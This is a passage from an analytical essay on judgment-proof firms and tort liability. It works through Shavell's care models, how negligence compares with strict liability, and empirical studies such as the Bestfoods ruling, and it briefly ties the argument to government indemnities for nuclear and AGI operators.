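# Judgment-proof operators and whether catastrophic tort liability deters

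## The argument that liability cannot deter a firm that cannot pay

A person or firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court would award against it. Lawyers sometimes reserve the word for people who own nothing. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) applied it to anyone who would fall short by any amount. By that definition large companies can be judgment-proof too, because an oil spill, an explosion or a drug with bad side effects can do more harm than the company is worth.

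Tort liability, the legal duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully or dangerously harmed, is one of the main ways the law gives dangerous businesses a reason to be careful. A business that cannot pay has less to fear from it. Some people extend this argument to government indemnities. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on payment for nuclear accidents, the United States indemnifies the contractors of its Department of Energy: if they cause such an accident, the government pays the damages they owe. If those contractors could never have paid for a catastrophe anyway, the promise would seem to reduce safety very little. The same reasoning would apply to a promise to indemnify whoever builds or runs artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

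### What tort liability is meant to do

The victim brings a tort suit, whereas the state brings a criminal case. If the victim wins, the judgment of liability normally obliges the injurer to pay a sum meant to shift the whole cost of the injury onto the injurer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, 2003). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law, which are to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers.

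A suit can also establish who was at fault. Some philosophers of law consider this one of tort's main purposes and understand tort as a way to redress wrongs, whereas economists understand it as a way to limit the cost of accidents. But Dean Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts examine the facts of almost none of the harms in question.

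Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, uses a numerical example to show how damages deter. An accident causes harm of 100, and an operator can choose among three levels of care. Care is whatever the operator spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less severe. In millions of dollars, his figures are as follows.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
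|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. It costs $3 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, while spending another $3 million would prevent only $2 million more.

Two legal rules can lead a firm to choose the moderate level of care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The firm then bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses the level of care with the smallest figure there. Under negligence, the more common rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires (due care). Suppose a court sets due care at the moderate level. A firm that spends $3 million on care owes nothing, while a firm that spends nothing can expect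 to pay $15 million in damages, so the firm spends the $3 million.

The firm bears the $10 million of expected harm that remains after moderate care under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. A firm under the negligence rule therefore has no reason to count that harm when it sets its activity level, or how much of the dangerous business it does, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that it will do too much. On the other hand, a court deciding a negligence case must determine what the firm did and what it should have done. Under strict liability the court needs to determine only the harm and who caused it, so a victim can win without anyone learning whether the firm was careless.

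Neither rule works as described unless the firm really does hand over $100 million when it loses.

### Insolvency, shield and indemnity

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets causes an accident that does $100 million in harm. Insolvency, a liability shield and an indemnity can each keep the firm from paying that sum, and people often conflate them.

If nobody steps in, the firm is insolvent. The victims sue, win a judgment for $100 million and collect $10 million (supposing that no bank or other creditor gets there first). The shareholders lose what they invested and ordinarily nothing more. The firm would have paid the same $10 million if the harm had been $20 million or $1 billion, so harm beyond what the firm is worth costs it nothing extra. In the table, moderate care cuts the chance of an accident by five percentage points. That is worth $5 million to a firm with $100 million to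 lose but only $500,000 to a firm with $10 million to lose, and the care costs $3 million in both cases. (Strictly, the $3 million comes out of the same $10 million, but allowing for this does not change the answer.) A firm that looked only at damages would therefore take no care under either rule.

A liability shield is a rule that removes or limits victims' claims. Under a complete shield, the victims collect nothing and the firm keeps its $10 million. Many shields are partial. The Congressional Research Service notes that statutes may cap or restrict damages, and Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models bear strict but capped liability for critical accidents, as in nuclear power. A $10 million cap would leave this firm's victims with the same amount as its insolvency would, but it would also limit the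 victims of a $10 billion firm to $10 million, even though that firm could pay more. The 2026 dispute over a federal liability shield for AI laboratories concerns this kind of rule.

Under an indemnity, victims can still sue the firm, but the state pays some or all of the damages. If they win $100 million, a first-dollar indemnity covers the full amount and the firm keeps its $10 million. Under an excess indemnity, the firm must pay damages up to a set amount and the state pays the rest. Liability insurance works in a similar way, except that the firm pays a premium, and an insurer who can observe the firm's precautions can charge a careless firm more. A firm may also have an unwritten indemnity, in that it expects the government to rescue it although nobody has promised to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this charity hazard and lists it separately from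 being judgment-proof, which makes sense because a firm with ample assets can also count on a rescue.

For the accident with $100 million of harm, the outcomes in millions of dollars are these:

| Situation | Victims receive | Firm pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm rich enough to pay | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Insolvency of the $10 million firm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Complete liability shield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
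| First-dollar indemnity | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Excess indemnity above $10 million | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The firm pays no damages under either a complete shield or a first-dollar indemnity, so damages give it the same incentives under both. The shield leaves victims uncompensated, while the indemnity can compensate them without improving deterrence. Shavell accordingly treats the victims' shortfall and the injurer's weakened incentive as separate problems. A complete shield also ends the suit and so prevents any finding of fault. Under an indemnity, victims still have a claim worth bringing, whereas few lawyers will spend much to win a judgment against a company with no assets or indemnity.

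When the state gives this firm a first-dollar indemnity, it removes a threat of only $10 million, because the firm never faced a threat of $100 million.

### The argument in five steps

That last comparison is the core of the case for thinking that an indemnity does little damage to safety. Set out in full, the case runs:

1. Liability can take from a firm only what it has.
2. Catastrophic harm far exceeds what operators have.
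3. So the threat of damages gives them little reason for care.
4. An indemnity removes only that threat.
5. So it removes little incentive.

Premise (1) is nearly a truism. If anything, it overstates what courts can collect, because, as Shavell observes, a firm can also move assets into a holding company, where victims may not be able to reach them. Liability gives an injurer with no assets no reason to reduce risk. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this point to companies that sell AI-generated legal help. It calls them a classic judgment-proof problem, since many are young firms with limited funds and will disregard any liability above their assets.

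Premise (2) is a factual claim about particular operators and accidents. In an illustration from the 1986 article, an electric utility with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The premise is plainly true for that utility but might not be for another operator, and theory cannot settle whether it is.

The argument depends mostly on step (3). Steps (1) and (2) establish that the threatened damages are smaller than the harm, but not that they are small. Ten million dollars is only a tenth of the $100 million harm, but it is everything the firm owns. Concluding that the firm has "little reason" to take care, rather than "less reason than the law of damages assumes", also requires that precautions against a catastrophe cost more than the firm would gain by lowering its own chance of ruin. With the figures in the table, they do. If moderate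 care cost $300,000 instead of $3 million, the firm would take it even with only $10 million to lose.

Whether (4) is true depends on which accidents the indemnity covers, the amount above which it applies, and whether it pays for lawyers as well as damages. Statement (5) is about a change in incentive and leaves open how careful the operator was to begin with. Accepting all five statements is no reason to feel reassured about operators, because the five statements together imply that damages never did much to make them careful. Safety would then have to come from something else, such as direct regulation or the fear of prison.

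### The opposing case

Critics of the argument answer that a firm may have substantial assets to lose, that most accidents are not catastrophic, and that firms also fear losses other than damages. These objections do not all apply to the same premise.

Whether (2) and (3) hold depends on the size of the firm's assets. A company worth tens of billions of dollars can pay for an accident that does $100 million of harm, and premise (2) is false of every accident up to the company's whole worth. Above that level (2) may hold, but (3) can still fail. On the table's figures, a firm with a little over $60 million would choose moderate care even though it could not pay the last $40 million of the judgment, because five per cent of $60 million is the $3 million that the care costs. Shavell gives a similar example in an endnote, in which a utility worth $200 million runs a plant that could do about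 $1 billion of harm. With its own $200 million at risk, the utility might well pay for extra inspections and better training. It might stop once somebody else covers the full $1 billion on terms that do not vary with those precautions. An indemnity could thus remove much of the incentive to take care, even from a firm that is judgment-proof by any definition.

One objection to (4), the claim that the indemnity removes only the threat of damages the firm could not have paid, is that most accidents are smaller than catastrophes. If the firm with $10 million has an accident that does $2 million of harm, it can pay in full, so liability deters it as the law intends. A first-dollar indemnity would remove that deterrent. An excess indemnity that starts at $10 million would not, so the objection applies only to some indemnities.

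Small accidents also cast doubt on (3), though less directly. An operator that trains its staff and maintains its equipment to avoid $2 million mishaps may also make a disaster less likely, even if it never considers one. This helps only to the extent that the same precautions work against both, and some do not. Shavell gives the example of an extra concrete shell around a reactor core, which would limit harm only if the core ruptured. The losses would then far exceed the owner's worth, so the prospect of paying damages gives the owner little reason to build the shell. In Shavell's account, limited assets weaken incentives mainly for precautions of this kind.

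Firms also fear defense costs (the cost of investigating, contesting and settling lawsuits, apart from the damages), lost customers and a ruined reputation. People often take care for reasons that have little to do with being sued. Shavell suggests, for example, that drivers are careful mainly because they fear injury or criminal penalties. Customers can also discipline a firm. If buyers can tell that one maker's water heaters tend to burst, they will count the expected damage as part of the price and buy from a competitor, even in a country with no liability law. But this works only when the people at risk buy from the firm and know the risk, which excludes strangers who live downwind of a plant. Trout similarly finds that market forces reinforce liability for product accidents and small risks but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that harm people outside the market.

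It is less obvious which premise these other losses count against. Their existence does not affect step (3), which concerns only damages. If an indemnity leaves them in place, they favour the conclusion, because a firm that is careful for the sake of its reputation will stay careful when the state pays its damages. A critic who holds that concern for reputation accounts for nearly all of a firm's care has therefore conceded (5).

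The objection counts against (4), because the indemnity there covers some of these other losses as well as the damages. It may pay the firm's lawyers, and it may keep the firm in business. A $10 million firm that expects another twenty years of profits has more to lose from bankruptcy than the $10 million its victims could collect, and an indemnity that saves it from bankruptcy protects those profits too.

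## How limited assets change the care a firm takes

The $10 million firm in the earlier example could choose only no care, moderate care or high care. Most firms can buy precautions in smaller steps, and the first steps tend to reduce risk the most. A firm that can stop partway may therefore take some care even if it could pay for only a fraction of the harm. Step (3) of the argument, that the threat of damages gives a judgment-proof firm little reason for care, holds only if that amount of care is small.

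Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and then Shavell in his 1986 article worked this out with much the same model.

### The model

Each year a firm spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident that year, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h, and the firm has assets A. Under strict liability the firm owes h but cannot pay more than A, so it pays whichever is smaller. The cost it expects to bear in a year is

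x + p(x)·min(h, A)

and it chooses the x that makes this sum smallest. The cost to society is x + p(x)·h, because somebody suffers the harm that the firm does not pay for. For a firm that can pay in full, the two sums are equal.

To find the firm's choice, consider one more dollar of care. It lowers the chance of an accident by a small amount, written −p′(x), and so saves the firm −p′(x)·min(h, A) in expected damages. The firm keeps spending as long as that saving is more than a dollar, and stops when

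−p′(x)·min(h, A) = 1.

The firm stops adding care when the last dollar spent on it saves exactly one dollar of expected damages. The socially optimal level of care is where −p′(x)·h = 1. If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than the harm, h, it stops short of that level, and it stops earlier the fewer assets it has.

Take an invented case in which an accident does $100 billion of harm and has a 2% chance of happening in any year if the firm takes no care. With x in millions of dollars, let

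p(x) = 0.02·e^(−x/100).

Every $69 million of care then halves the remaining risk. For this function −p′(x) is p(x)/100, so under the stopping rule the firm spends on care until its expected damages fall to $100 million a year. A firm that can pay the whole $100 billion reaches that point when the risk is 0.1%, which takes about $300 million of care. A firm with $10 billion reaches it at a risk of 1%, which takes about $69 million. A firm with $5 billion or less spends nothing, because even at the initial risk of 2% its expected damages are no more than $100 million.

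| Assets ($ billion) | Care ($ million a year) | Annual risk | Firm's cost: care plus expected damages ($ million) | Society's cost: care plus expected harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 69 | 1% | 169 | 1,069 |
| 20 | 139 | 0.5% | 239 | 639 |
| 40 | 208 | 0.25% | 308 | 458 |
| 100 or more | 300 | 0.1% | 400 | 400 |

### How much the first precautions achieve

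The firm with $10 billion could pay a tenth of the harm. It spends $69 million on care, a little under a quarter of what a solvent firm would spend, but removes more than half of the risk that a solvent firm would remove, because the first dollars spent reduce risk the most. This lowers expected harm by $1 billion a year. Liability therefore seems to deter this firm more than slightly, even though the firm leaves the public with ten times the risk it should.

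The result depends heavily on how much each dollar of precaution reduces the risk. If precautions were ten times as effective as in the table, so that $6.9 million halved the risk, the $10 billion firm would spend about $30 million and bring the risk down to 0.1%. Only firms with less than $500 million would spend nothing. If precautions were a fifth as effective as in the table, the $10 billion firm would spend nothing, as would any firm with less than $25 billion, but a firm that could pay for the full harm would spend nearly $700 million. The $10 billion firm can pay a tenth of the harm in all these cases, so that fraction alone does not show how much liability deters it.

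The threshold also rises as accidents become rarer. If the risk without any care were 0.2% instead of 2%, and spending $69 million on care still halved it, liability would not affect the care taken by a firm with less than $50 billion in assets. Each precaution would remove a tenth as much risk, so a firm would need ten times as much at stake before liability gave it a reason to take any.

In the 1986 model, firms with assets below some threshold take no care. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how much the first precautions reduce risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, assumed that they reduce it very sharply, so any firm with assets takes at least a little care. Either assumption about the first precautions is reasonable for some activities, but if a technology has never caused a catastrophe, nobody can estimate the shape of p(x)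 from accident records.

Firms may also escape liability because, for example, victims cannot prove what caused their injuries. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) distinguish this problem from insolvency in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A firm that courts hold liable only some of the time pays, on average, for a fraction of the harm it does, whereas an insolvent firm pays in full up to the value of its assets. In the simple model, both problems weaken care in the same way, and their effects multiply. In the example, a $10 billion firm with an even chance of escaping liability has an effective stake of $5 billion, which is just low enough for it to take no care.

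### Why negligence holds up longer

Taking due care frees a firm from liability under negligence, but only lowers its chance of having to pay under strict liability. The firm therefore gains much more from due care under negligence, and may take it even though it could not pay for the whole harm.

Suppose the court sets due care at the ideal $300 million. A firm with $40 billion in assets can spend that amount and avoid liability. If it is negligent instead, its best plan is the one in the table, which is to spend $208 million on care and expect to pay $100 million in damages. That totals $308 million, so the firm complies. For a firm with $30 billion, negligence costs $279 million, so it does not comply. The two options cost the same for a firm with about $37 billion, which is the harm divided by e (about 2.718). Ganuza and Gomez (2003) find the same fraction in *Optimal Negligence Rule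 under Limited Liability*, using an example of the same mathematical form.

Firms worth between $37 billion and $100 billion therefore take ideal care under negligence but too little under strict liability. Under negligence, annual spending on care drops from $300 million to $200 million when a firm's worth falls just below $37 billion, and the risk nearly triples. Firms below that threshold take the same care under either rule.

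Ganuza and Gomez conclude from this that a court can get more care from a poor firm by demanding less. The $10 billion firm ignores a due-care standard of $300 million because being negligent costs it only $169 million. If the standard were $168 million instead, the firm would comply, raising its care from $69 million and cutting the risk from 1% to about 0.37%. Even a firm with $2 billion, which takes no care under strict liability, would meet a standard set just under $40 million. But the court would have to know what the firm is worth and be willing to hold that a poor firm may run a dangerous plant less carefully than a rich one.

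Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan raise a more damaging objection about causation. A negligent firm can avoid liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with due care. The $40 billion firm that spends $208 million runs a 0.25% risk, compared with 0.1% under due care, so two in five of its accidents would have happened anyway. If the firm could always show which ones, its expected damages would fall from $100 million to $60 million. Being negligent would then cost it $268 million in total, less than the $300 million for due care. The same holds for every firm with assets below the harm, so the $37 billion threshold disappears and a negligence rule does no better than strict liability.

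How much of the advantage remains in practice depends on how hard it is to prove whether a disaster was unavoidable, and on who bears the burden of proof. If the firm must prove that it was unavoidable and the evidence was destroyed with the plant, the threat of liability stays close to its full strength. If the victims must prove that better care would have saved them, the missing evidence helps the firm.

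### Too much of the activity

A firm also decides whether to run the dangerous business at all. Under strict liability, it goes ahead when its gain exceeds the figure in the fourth column of the table, although it should go ahead only when its gain exceeds the figure in the fifth.

A plant that would earn $600 million a year before the cost of care and accidents should be built if its owner can pay in full for the harm it causes, because it would then cost society $400 million a year. If the $10 billion firm ran the same plant, it would cost society $1,069 million a year, more than it earns, so it should not be built. But that firm bears only $169 million of the cost, so it builds the plant and expects a profit of $431 million a year. Shavell observed in 2005 that parties with the fewest assets create the most risk when they engage in an activity and have the weakest reason to stay out of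 it.

A negligence rule leads even rich firms to engage in somewhat too much risky activity, and insolvency makes the excess worse. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that safety regulation has the same problem, because a firm that obeys the regulations does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

Liability can keep a firm out of a business even when it no longer affects how much care the firm takes. Liability does not lead the $5 billion firm to take any precautions, but the firm still expects to lose $100 million a year to accidents and will turn down a project that earns less than that. The five-step argument covers only care, so it omits this incentive, which a first-dollar indemnity would also remove.

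### When care uses up the victims' money

The analysis so far has assumed that spending on care does not reduce the firm's assets. That assumption fits precautions that take effort rather than money, such as paying attention while driving. But a railway that installs crossing gates pays for them with money that accident victims could otherwise have collected. T. Randolph Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) shows that this reduction in assets can reverse the usual result, and Miceli and Segerson's *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (2002) gives a simpler version of his model.

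If an accident would bankrupt the firm, it pays whatever it has left after buying care. Its expected cost becomes

x + p(x)·(A − x)

and it stops spending when

−p′(x)·(A − x) = 1 − p(x).

When a firm pays for care out of the assets it could lose in an accident, it has slightly less to protect. But a dollar of care also costs it less than a dollar, because with probability p(x) an accident would have taken that dollar anyway. Miceli and Segerson call this a subsidy to care, which victims provide by collecting less. If the subsidy is large enough, a firm whose assets fall only a little short of the harm will spend more on care than is ideal, and will cut back once it has enough assets to pay in full.

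Shavell points out in a footnote to the 2005 article that Beard's effect matters less the lower the probability of harm, so it does little to make liability a deterrent to catastrophe. The effect is small in the example, where the risk is 2% or less and the discount on a dollar of care is therefore at most two cents. The $10 billion firm spends $69.6 million instead of $69.3 million, and the threshold below which firms do nothing falls from $5 billion to $4.9 billion. Only firms worth between about $100.2 billion and $100.3 billion spend too much, and they overspend by at most $100,000 a year. If the chance of an accident were 40%, a dollar of care would cost the firm 60 cents, and the effect could be large. Trout also concludes that Beard's effect does not offset judgment-proofness for rare catastrophes.

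When a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm it causes, money it spends on care reduces the damages it can pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that this effect does not arise under a liability cap. If a statute limits the firm's liability to $10 billion, spending on care does not lower the limit.

Beard considered only strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, compared it with negligence and found that when care costs money, companies take more care under strict liability, the opposite of Shavell's ranking. When care costs no money and the injurer dislikes risk, negligence leads to more care, as in Shavell's ranking. MacMinn's result depends on the chance of having to pay, which is lower under negligence if firms escape liability for accidents they could not have prevented. A firm that is less likely to pay gets a smaller subsidy. The size of this effect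 also depends on how common accidents are, and for the $10 billion firm it is about $100,000 of care a year.

Miceli and Segerson also allow for the cost of going to court. Victims will not sue a firm whose assets are worth less than the two sides' combined trial costs, so such a firm can ignore liability. A slightly richer firm might spend money on care just to become too poor to be worth suing. After a $100 billion accident, these effects would matter only if the operator had almost no assets, as might be the case for a subsidiary set up to hold one hazardous plant.

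### Precautions that limit the size of the harm

All the precautions discussed so far make an accident less likely. Lifeboats and seat belts instead reduce the harm an accident causes. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) showed in *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* that insolvency affects the two kinds of precaution differently.

In a variant of the example, the chance of an accident stays at 2% a year whatever the firm does, and care reduces the harm at the same rate as it previously reduced the risk. Each $69 million spent on care now halves the harm. Ideal care still costs $300 million, and it reduces the harm from $100 billion to $5 billion.

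The $10 billion firm can expect to lose $200 million a year to accidents if it takes no care. If it spent $100 million on care, an accident would do $37 billion of harm instead of $100 billion, but the firm would still lose everything it has. Its expected losses begin to fall only after it has spent $230 million, when the harm drops below $10 billion. Even at the ideal level of care, its total cost would be $400 million, twice the cost of taking no care, so it takes none.

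When precautions limit the harm from an accident, every firm with more than about $20 billion in assets spends the full $300 million, and no firm spends an intermediate amount. When precautions reduce the chance of an accident instead, the $10 billion firm halves the risk and a $25 billion firm spends only $161 million. The poorer firm thus takes less care with harm-limiting precautions, while the richer firm takes more. A negligence rule lowers the $20 billion threshold to about $15 billion, and the causation defence does not raise it again.

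If the $10 billion firm had taken ideal care, an accident would have cost $5 billion, which it could have paid. It is judgment-proof only because it chose to be careless. So comparing an operator's assets with the worst case doesn't always show whether it can pay, because the size of the worst case may depend on how the operator responds to liability. Kim and Koh (2019) find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that it can be best to ban poor firms of this kind from the activity, since they take no precautions at all.

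Many firms can both prevent accidents and limit the damage they do, and may trade one kind of precaution for the other. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, give this as a second reason, besides Beard's, why a firm facing insolvency might overspend on precaution. A firm that expects to lose everything in any accident gains a great deal by avoiding one but nothing by limiting the damage, so it may put more than is ideal into prevention and nothing into containment or evacuation plans. Such a firm would have few accidents but be badly prepared for any it had. Its good record would therefore be a poor guide to how much harm an accident would do.

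### What the model leaves out

Shavell wrote the 2005 model for individuals and expected many but not all of its conclusions to hold for firms. The model leaves out the future profits that a firm's owners lose in bankruptcy. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose 2017 model Trout describes, call the incentive to protect those profits a survival motive.

A firm may take much more care if bankruptcy would also cost its owners future profits. Suppose the owners of the $10 billion firm would lose another $20 billion in future profits in bankruptcy, beyond what the victims could get by selling the business. They would act as if they had $30 billion at stake, spending about $179 million on care and cutting the risk to a third of one per cent. A young firm with $1 billion in assets and the same future profits to lose would spend about $144 million, compared with nothing in the basic model. If assets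 and lost profits together exceeded the harm, the firm would take more than the ideal amount of care.

This analysis assumes that an accident is the main threat to the firm's survival. Evans and Gilpatric found that a firm more likely to fail for ordinary commercial reasons takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. Spending on safety hastens its failure, and it may not survive long enough for an accident to matter. Trout cites studies in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These findings fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that such firms could not afford precautions.

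The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the managers who set the safety budget do not own the assets at risk and may stay only a few years. At the $10 billion firm, a manager who stays for five years and spends the $69 million annually has a 95% chance of leaving before any accident. Cancelling the precautions lowers that chance to 90% but raises reported profits over the five years by nearly $350 million. A manager whose pay depends on those profits may well cancel the precautions. Trout adds that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, although they sometimes exaggerate them. But managers also risk prison, which shareholders rarely do, and a disaster can end a manager's career.

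Competition also affects how much care firms take, though the direction of the effect is less certain. In the simplest models, it doesn't change how careful firms are to avoid harming strangers, and studies conflict on whether firms in concentrated industries do more to control pollution. Trout identifies conditions under which competition should reduce care. Safety research is often a large cost that a firm pays before it sells anything, so it is worth less to each firm when many divide the market. Rivals may also copy the results for free.

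A firm in a race may also gain more by investing in its product than by spending on care. Suppose the $10 billion firm cannot raise more capital, and each dollar it invests in its product returns two. The firm will then spend a dollar on care only if doing so saves at least two dollars in expected damages. The threshold doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion, and the firm stops taking even the precautions that would have halved the risk.

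## Studies of firms whose exposure to liability changed

The models in the last section take a firm's assets as given. In practice, owners have some control over how much they stand to lose, and sometimes a court or legislature changes that amount for many firms at once. Economists have used both facts to test whether firms take less care when victims can collect less from them.

### Arranging to have little to lose

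Taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many victims who won in court could not collect. Most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance. A cab owner's main asset was the medallion, the licence to operate, which was worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that seizing one would have gained a victim little. Owners of large fleets also split their cabs among many companies with two or three medallions each, so a victim could pursue only the company whose cab had hit them. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes a man who was permanently disabled in an accident. A jury awarded him $3.2 million, but he settled for $132,000.

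A corporation can do the same by putting each hazardous plant or ship into a single-purpose subsidiary, a company that owns little else. As a shareholder, the parent ordinarily loses only what it invested. Courts will "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay if it has abused the arrangement, for instance by committing fraud or ignoring the formalities that keep the two companies separate. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget do not normally count as abuse, so the parent can decide how much the plant spends on safety while risking only its investment in the subsidiary. In the last section's example, a $100 billion group that ran its most dangerous business through a $5 billion subsidiary would have the same reason to fear damages as the $5 billion firm, which took no care at all.

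Companies also set up subsidiaries to save tax or to raise money more easily, so the number of subsidiaries is a poor measure of how many exist to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied the growth of small firms in hazardous industries and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. As Che and Spier summarise their account, large companies were closing their risky operations and buying the same work from small firms.

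Ringleb and Wiggins counted firms rather than injuries, so their estimate doesn't show that the small firms were more careless than the large ones they replaced. Hazardous industries also changed in other ways over those years. For example, new federal safety and environmental rules may have burdened large firms more, which would also have favoured small ones.

Other studies found the opposite response to liability. Brooks (2002), whom Che and Spier cite, argued that higher liability for oil spills led oil companies to bring more of the business in-house, perhaps because they needed to supervise it more closely. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that scientists later identified as carcinogens. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with healthy cash flows, which gave future claimants more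 to collect. Gormley and Matsa attribute this mainly to managers wanting the firm to survive because their own jobs and wealth depended on it.

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that liability was dying because American businesses were adopting legal structures that put their assets beyond the reach of anyone who won a judgment against them. A firm could pledge its assets to lenders, who are paid before accident victims in bankruptcy. It could also sell its future income, such as franchise fees or the proceeds of an oil reserve, to a separate company. James J. White replied in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998) that the accounts of large public companies showed no such trend. His evidence is a good reason to doubt LoPucki's claim, but it doesn't cover small firms such as a New York taxi fleet. These structures may be open to every firm but attract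 mainly small ones with few other reasons to stay solvent.

Steven Schwarcz objected that selling an asset does not by itself put anything out of victims' reach, because the firm receives cash that they can take instead. Che and Spier accept this but point out that owners can pay the cash to themselves as dividends or salaries before any accident happens.

Their model shows what an owner gains by doing so. An entrepreneur buys a $300 medallion with borrowed money and will earn $200 from it, with a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender ranks ahead of victims, the loan is safe and carries no interest. If the lender ranks behind them, it loses everything in an accident, so it demands $333 back. The last row of the table extends their figures to a case where the entrepreneur borrows $500 against both the medallion and its earnings and takes the extra $200 up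 front.

| Loan | Victims receive after an accident | Owner loses in an accident | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender ranks ahead of victims | $200 | $200 | $180 |
| $300, lender ranks behind victims | $500 | $167 | $150 |
| $500, lender ranks ahead of victims | 0 | 0 | $200 |

When the lender ranks ahead of the victims, the victims receive less, but for a loan of a given size the owner has more reason to drive carefully, because cheaper credit leaves the owner with more to lose. However, the owner does best by borrowing as much as possible, and then has no financial reason to avoid accidents. Che and Spier propose letting lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a fixed amount, so that borrowing more would give the owner no further protection from victims' claims.

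Step (2) of the argument is that catastrophic harm far exceeds what operators have. When an operator can choose its own structure, that gap is therefore partly its own choice. Comparing a subsidiary's balance sheet with the worst accident may show mainly how well the parent has shielded its assets from claims.

### Parent companies after the Bestfoods ruling

The US Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Clean-ups cost $43 million on average, and some have cost hundreds of millions. When a subsidiary could not pay, the government often pursued its parent as an "operator" of the site. In 1998 the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to collect from parent companies.

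Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Seven of the eleven regional circuits held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some of these circuits, if it merely could have. The other four required the government to pierce the corporate veil. The Supreme Court largely sided with those four, ruling that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling immediately gave more protection to parents of plants in the seven circuits and changed little for parents of plants in the other four.

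In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. They focused on ground pollution, such as waste put into landfills, because Superfund clean-ups mainly address it. Their main analysis compared plants with the same parent, and plants releasing the same chemical, so a company-wide policy change or an industry-wide change in the use of a solvent could not produce the result.

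Ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others in the five years after the ruling. Among plants with publicly traded parents, Akey and Appel put the rise at about 17%. They found no change in output and almost none in employment, but plants became less likely to modify equipment or processes to prevent pollution. The share of records showing such a change, about 5% on average, fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. In the terms of the last section, the plants reduced their care but not their activity level. Akey and Appel's explanation is that preventing ground pollution often means buying equipment, a cost that does not rise with each unit the plant makes.

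Several checks suggest that the ruling caused the change. The ruling could not protect plants without a parent company, and these plants did not pollute more. Emissions to air and water, which Superfund clean-ups rarely concern, showed no clear change either. The increase occurred only among subsidiaries with below-median credit scores, as expected if parents were responding to the ruling, since a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Around the oral arguments, shares of parents with many affected plants rose roughly 0.8% to 1.5% more than those of other parents, though investors did not react to the decision itself.

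Some subsidiaries also became less able to pay. The chance that a subsidiary had a high-risk credit score rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left their subsidiaries with less money once they no longer expected to cover any shortfall, which is the behaviour LoPucki warned of. Extra clean-up costs could also explain the rise.

The figure of 5% to 9% is less exact than it looks. Nearly 85% of the records in the sample show no ground pollution, and Akey and Appel included them by analysing the logarithm of one plus the pounds released. This method combines plants that began polluting the ground with plants that polluted more, and the resulting percentage can depend on the unit of measurement, though they say that adding 1,000 instead of one made no material difference. Among plants that polluted the ground before the ruling, they found a similar increase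 of 7.5% to 9.6%. The plants also report their own releases. The ruling changed the law in only seven circuits, so there are few independent comparisons, but the result held when Akey and Appel left out each circuit in turn.

The ruling removed only part of the threat of liability, so an increase of that size does not show that liability does little. Subsidiaries remained liable up to the value of their own assets, other laws still regulated waste at working plants, and even before 1998 the government could not always hold the parent liable. The weaker subsidiaries still cut back on prevention when their parents stood to lose less, which is evidence against the strongest version of step (3), that damages do not influence an operator that could not pay them in full.

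### Drillers who had to insure their clean-up costs

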